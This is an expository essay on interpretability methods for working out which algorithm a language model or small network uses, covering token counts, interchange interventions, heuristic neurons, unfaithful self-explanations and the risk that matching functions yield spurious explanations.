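As problems get larger and harder, a reasoning model can write more tokens as well as become less accurate. Researchers have begun to treat the number of tokens much as psychologists treat response times.

If a model writes out its steps, the number of steps can distinguish between algorithms that always give the right answer. Counting up from 47 takes 38 steps to add 38 and 380 steps to add 380, while the column method needs only one more column for the larger sum. A model whose token count barely changes between the two sums isn't writing out every step of counting up.

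On some tasks, token counts tend to be higher on problems that people find harder. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes earlier work on seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic and logic, in which the correlation between token counts and people's average response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. As the paper also points out, such correlations don't show that people and models use the same algorithm, since nearly any method takes longer on a harder problem.

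Comparing specific features of the problems is more useful. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that carries slow people down when a sum is written in digits, but not significantly when it is written in words. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used significantly more tokens for carries in digit sums at all three of its effort settings, and reproduced the difference between digits and words better than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. A model that simply wrote more about every longer problem probably wouldn't show this pattern.

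However, a match between people's answer times and a model's token counts may partly reflect the length of the questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of reasoning to the best explanation, found that people took longer to answer longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67. After the researchers removed the effect of length, GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still tracked people's times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more tokens about the words that took people longer, but found no general match across the reasoning models it tested.

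In the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues, the models wrote more tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the size at which they began to fail. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the drop as a possible sign that the models recognised that they couldn't finish. Lawsen estimates that listing every move for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, so we can more safely conclude only that a model whose working is much shorter than that can't have gone through the whole solution before answering.

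A longer chain of working doesn't always mean a problem needed more steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often checks an answer several times after reaching it. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes counting only the tokens whose predictions keep changing until the network's later layers. This might be a better measure of effort, but calculating it requires access to the activations.

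## Does opening the network settle what outputs leave open?

No set of questions can distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input, such as the two depth trackers. Swapping activations between runs of the network sometimes can, but researchers have found networks that pass the internal tests for several algorithms at once.

### Four ways to check a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. They proposed four candidates:

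- **Left boundary.** Check whether the price is above the lower limit and store the result. Check the upper limit while producing the answer.
- **Both boundaries.** Store the results of both checks, and answer yes if the price passes both.
- **Midpoint.** Find the middle of the range, and answer yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
- **Bracket.** Store the two limits as a single interval, and check whether the price is inside it.

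All four always give the right answer, but they predict different results when we swap their stored values. Suppose the base question has limits of 3.00 and 7.00 and a price of 2.00, so the answer is no. The source question has limits of 4.00 and 8.00 and a price of 6.00.

| Candidate | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer to the base question |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | "above the lower limit" | Yes, since 2.00 is below 7.00 |
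| Both boundaries | "above the lower limit" | Yes, for the same reason |
| Midpoint | 6.00 | No, since 2.00 is 4.00 away and half the width is 2.00 |
| Bracket | 4.00 to 8.00 | No, since 2.00 is outside |

Nobody knew which of Alpaca's activations might hold these values, so Wu and colleagues searched for them. For each candidate, they trained a rotation of the activations (a change of axes) so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates would change Alpaca's answers as the candidate predicted. They repeated the search at seven layers and many positions in the text. The table shows the best score for each candidate and roughly what a random rotation would score.

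| Candidate | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Both boundaries | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket | 72% | 60% |

Alpaca got 85% of the questions right. The two boundary candidates beat a random rotation by about 40 points, while the other two candidates beat it by only about 10. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits separately.

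We can't tell from the scores whether Alpaca stores one check or two, since a network that stores both would also pass the test for the left boundary. Wu and colleagues think the score for both boundaries is lower because two values are harder to find at once. They also warn that a low score doesn't disprove a candidate. Alpaca might store a midpoint in a form that no rotation can isolate.

They then tested the candidate with both boundaries on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. It still scored 71%, and the swaps worked best in much the same layers and positions as before. Alpaca may therefore use the same procedure on these questions and narrowly miss the right answer. This supports the view that failures can come from faulty execution, which Alpaca's wrong answers alone would not have shown.

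Alpaca's errors could still have been useful. The researchers used only ranges 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones. Neither boundary check involves the width of the range, so the boundary candidates don't explain why width affected Alpaca's accuracy.

### Tracking shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used both outputs and internal tests. They trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 shuffles and report the objects' order after each one. A shuffle might swap the first two objects or move the last one to the front.

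They considered four candidates. The sequential algorithm applies one shuffle per layer. The parallel algorithm works out the final order in a fixed number of layers, however many shuffles there are. The associative algorithm merges neighbouring pairs of shuffles, then pairs of the results, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 128.

The parity-associative algorithm finds a rearrangement's parity in the network's early layers, then works out the rest by merging. Parity is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to build, and it is the same for every way of building that rearrangement. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity halves the options.

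We can rule out the sequential algorithm without looking inside the network. Pythia-160M, the main model studied, has 12 layers, so at one shuffle per layer it could apply only about a dozen, but it learned to handle 100.

The associative and parity-associative algorithms leave different patterns in the outputs:

| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| On longer sequences | The order and its parity start to go wrong at the same length | The parity stays right for longer than the order does |
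| During training | The model learns the order and the parity together | The model learns the parity first, then the order |

The associative and parity-associative algorithms also differ inside the network. If a model uses the parity-associative algorithm, a probe should be able to read the parity from its early layers. Li and colleagues also ran each model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first shuffle, then pasted activations from the original run into the run on the copy. Under the associative algorithm, pasting should either restore the original answer or have no effect, depending on the layer and the number of positions pasted. Under the parity-associative algorithm, there should also be a middle region where pasting only partly restores the answer, because the model has recovered some information about the order but not its parity.

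Each model that Li and colleagues analysed in detail matched one of these two algorithms, and the probes and the pasting experiments always indicated the same one. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up with different algorithms. Li and colleagues describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using a given algorithm, because the models' real procedures are probably more complicated.

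In one experiment, five models trained on sequences of up to 25 shuffles all gave the right order and parity. When training moved on to 50 shuffles, the two associative models could already handle the extra length, but the three parity-associative ones could not. A researcher who tested only short sequences would have missed this difference.

Once Li and colleagues had matched the output patterns to the internal ones, they used outputs alone to classify other models early in training. This saved a lot of work, but it assumes the match also holds for models whose internals they did not examine.

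### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Internal studies of addition have not found one tidy procedure. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder when divided by some number. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers between 80 and 99, and another the scores of all answers ending in 5. Only 85 and 95 would be raised by both, and other neurons could favour 85.

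Researchers found these neurons by studying sums written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons also work for word problems and Python code. The model's outputs gave reason to doubt it, since Llama 3 8B got 75% of a set of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

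For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons near the top of all three lists. When they replaced the activations of these shared neurons with average values, the model quickly became worse at arithmetic. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect. When they kept the shared neurons and replaced the others in the later layers with averages, the model retained most of its ability to add and subtract.

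Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in words or code but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and at least 80% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures in one format come from the state of a shared set of neurons, not from a separate procedure for each format.

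The copying experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the copied neurons may carry the finished answer. The researchers labelled the patterns that the shared neurons respond to. For addition in symbols, about 79% of the labels describe the answer, such as its range or its digits, and the rest describe the numbers being added. A probe could also read the answer from the activations more than half the time by layer 19, and the shared neurons come from layer 16 onwards. Copying the result across would still correct the failure even if the model worked out the answer differently in each format.

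### Asking a model how it added

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add numbers. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. For 47 + 38, the first path might give "about 84" and the second "ends in 5", and the number closest to 84 that ends in 5 is 85.

When asked how it had added, the model described the column method, in which you carry the one. A researcher who relied on this explanation would have concluded that the model used that method. Its training data presumably contained many explanations of the column method and few of the method the model actually used, so it's not surprising that it gave the usual one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which language models' explanations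 of their answers were unfaithful to how they reached them.

Pylyshyn counted a person's account of her steps as evidence about her intermediate states. An explanation that a model writes after its answer is weaker evidence than steps it writes out beforehand, because the answer can't depend on text that comes later.

The two paths also change what some wrong answers imply. If the last digit is right but the rough estimate is off by more than 5, the answer will be off by exactly 10. For example, an estimate of 91 for 47 + 38 would lead to 95 instead of 85. The errors of exactly 10 that Levy and Geva report are therefore evidence against a model that uses only a rough estimate, but not against one that also has a path for the last digit.

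Testing more sums could distinguish the two-path model from a faulty carry. A noisy estimate of the carry should often be wrong on sums like 46 + 34, where the units add to exactly 10, but rarely on sums like 42 + 43. If the error in the rough size doesn't depend on the units, the two-path model should be off by 10 about equally often on both kinds of sum.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. A number's position around the helix can give its last digit, and its position along the helix can give its size. The two paths separate size from digits in a similar way, as do neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. The three accounts may therefore describe the same kind of computation in different terms, but the similarity isn't enough to show this.

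### What counts as the algorithm?

A rule that gives only the last digit doesn't produce a full answer that we can compare with the network's. We can test it together with a rule that gives the rough size, but only after specifying how the two combine, including which takes precedence when they conflict.

Ruling out an algorithm as a network's complete procedure also doesn't rule out that the network combines it with others. Park and colleagues' networks blended two or more algorithms, and a network could similarly use the column method for some digits and remembered facts for others.

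A description of the algorithm that listed every neuron involved might predict the model's answers well, but it would be much harder to understand than the column method. Naganna and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the last 16 layers to come close to the full model's performance on addition and subtraction. That is roughly 1,600 to 8,000 neurons, each with its own pattern.

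A narrower question may be more useful, such as how the model finds the last digit. We could test an answer by silencing neurons and examining the resulting errors. If certain neurons supply the last digit, silencing them should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, such as 84 or 87 instead of 85. Silencing the neurons that supply the rough size should produce answers with the right last digit but the wrong size, such as 75 or 95. If silencing each group produced the same mix of errors, the network probably doesn't divide the work this way.

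### Thousands of explanations for one small network

So far, we have assumed that internal tests point to one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

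There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and answer "true" if either check succeeds. Only the first method computes "both are true" as an intermediate value.

The researchers used two common strategies for explaining a network:

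- **Start with the network.** They looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers when they removed the rest. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
- **Start with the algorithm.** They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They accepted a match only if every swap changed the output as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

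The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 for searches that started with the network and 8 for searches that started with the algorithm. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the search started with the algorithm, and none did when it started with the network.

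These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about which algorithm a network uses. If the same formula matches two different groups of neurons, the researchers count two explanations, because they also want to know where in the network the algorithm is. The largest totals come from the strategy that starts with the network, and that strategy doesn't test the labels by swapping values.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations that fit, at least up to four operations, so a network that does many things might have fewer of them. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

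Méloux and colleagues don't think choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a circuit with one extra neuron might still be the right one. They also discuss a more practical standard, under which several explanations are acceptable if each helps us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't tell us which algorithm the network runs.

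### How complicated can the match be?

To test a candidate algorithm, researchers have to match its values to the network's activations. Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations in this matching when they looked for the price checks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible function is allowed, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

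The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Since the activations differ for every input, a complicated enough function can identify the input from them and assign the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the function's inverse can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The match is perfect, but the function may have done the computation that we attribute to the network.

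The matching function plays the same role as the translation in Anderson's argument about theories of the mind. Unlike Anderson, we know the system completely, but we still have to decide which translations to allow.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, using a version of the task with two pairs of shapes. With linear functions, which include rotations, the candidate that checks each pair matched a trained network's first layers better than its last. This seemed to show where the network stored the checks. With more complicated functions, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. The most complicated functions also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

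They then gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one. Only the two larger Pythia models learned the task, but the researchers could match the candidate to the smaller ones too. With random weights, models of every size gave a perfect match.

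Linear functions were more discriminating. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only when training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, so we may miss the true algorithm if we allow only linear functions. If we allow much more complicated functions, we may accept false algorithms. The researchers see no principled way to choose between these risks.

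The theorem doesn't show that researchers will find these matches from limited data, or that the matches will work on new inputs. We can therefore test a match on inputs that weren't used to find it. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested it on prices between 2.51 and 5.51. It scored 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. The rotations also worked almost as well when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question or asked Alpaca to answer "True" or "False".

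When they tried the same search on a LLaMA model with random weights, the best match scored 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. It fell to 0% on their checks with new ranges, extra text and different answers. This is reassuring about Alpaca, but the search used only rotations. We could run the same checks on Sutter and colleagues' random networks to find out whether the checks also expose false matches made with more complicated functions.

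Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend checking any internal finding by running the same analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results. When neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, the standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. A probe on a BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The comparison would catch errors like these, but the researchers call it "a very low bar". An analysis could pass it by detecting something the network learned and still be wrong about the algorithm.

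### How many candidates survive both kinds of test?

An internal test can rule out candidate algorithms that fit the outputs, but it can't add any. The question is how many it rules out and whether only one remains.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that use three basic logical operations, leaving out versions that differ only in the order of their inputs. All 56 give the right answer on all four inputs, so outputs can't rule out any of them. When the researchers tested every formula on one trained network, only four had a perfect match inside it. The internal test ruled out the other 52 but could not distinguish between those four.

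This result is for one tiny network, and the proportion could be very different for others. It also doesn't show whether outputs add anything to the internal test, because the swaps already covered every possible input. Swaps never cover every possible input to a language model, so new inputs can eliminate candidates that passed an internal test on familiar ones, as longer sequences could have done for the models tracking shuffled objects.

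The result also depends on the matching rule. If the rule allowed any reversible function, Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that internal tests would eliminate few or no candidates, as long as the theorem's assumptions held.

To measure the effect of combining the evidence, we could build networks that run known algorithms. We would list the candidate algorithms in advance, then count how many remain after testing with ordinary outputs, with diagnostic inputs, with interventions, and with all three together. Because we would know the true algorithm, we could check that the tests had not eliminated it. We would also need to fix the permitted matching functions before seeing the results, and repeat the tests on random networks.

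In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make small changes to the networks and check whether one network's activations can come to resemble the other's. In a simple task, this method separated algorithms the researchers had designed to be different. We could use it to compare an unknown network with one built for each candidate algorithm. If the unknown network resembled none of them, that would suggest the true algorithm wasn't among the candidates, which we could easily miss if we only compared the candidates' scores.
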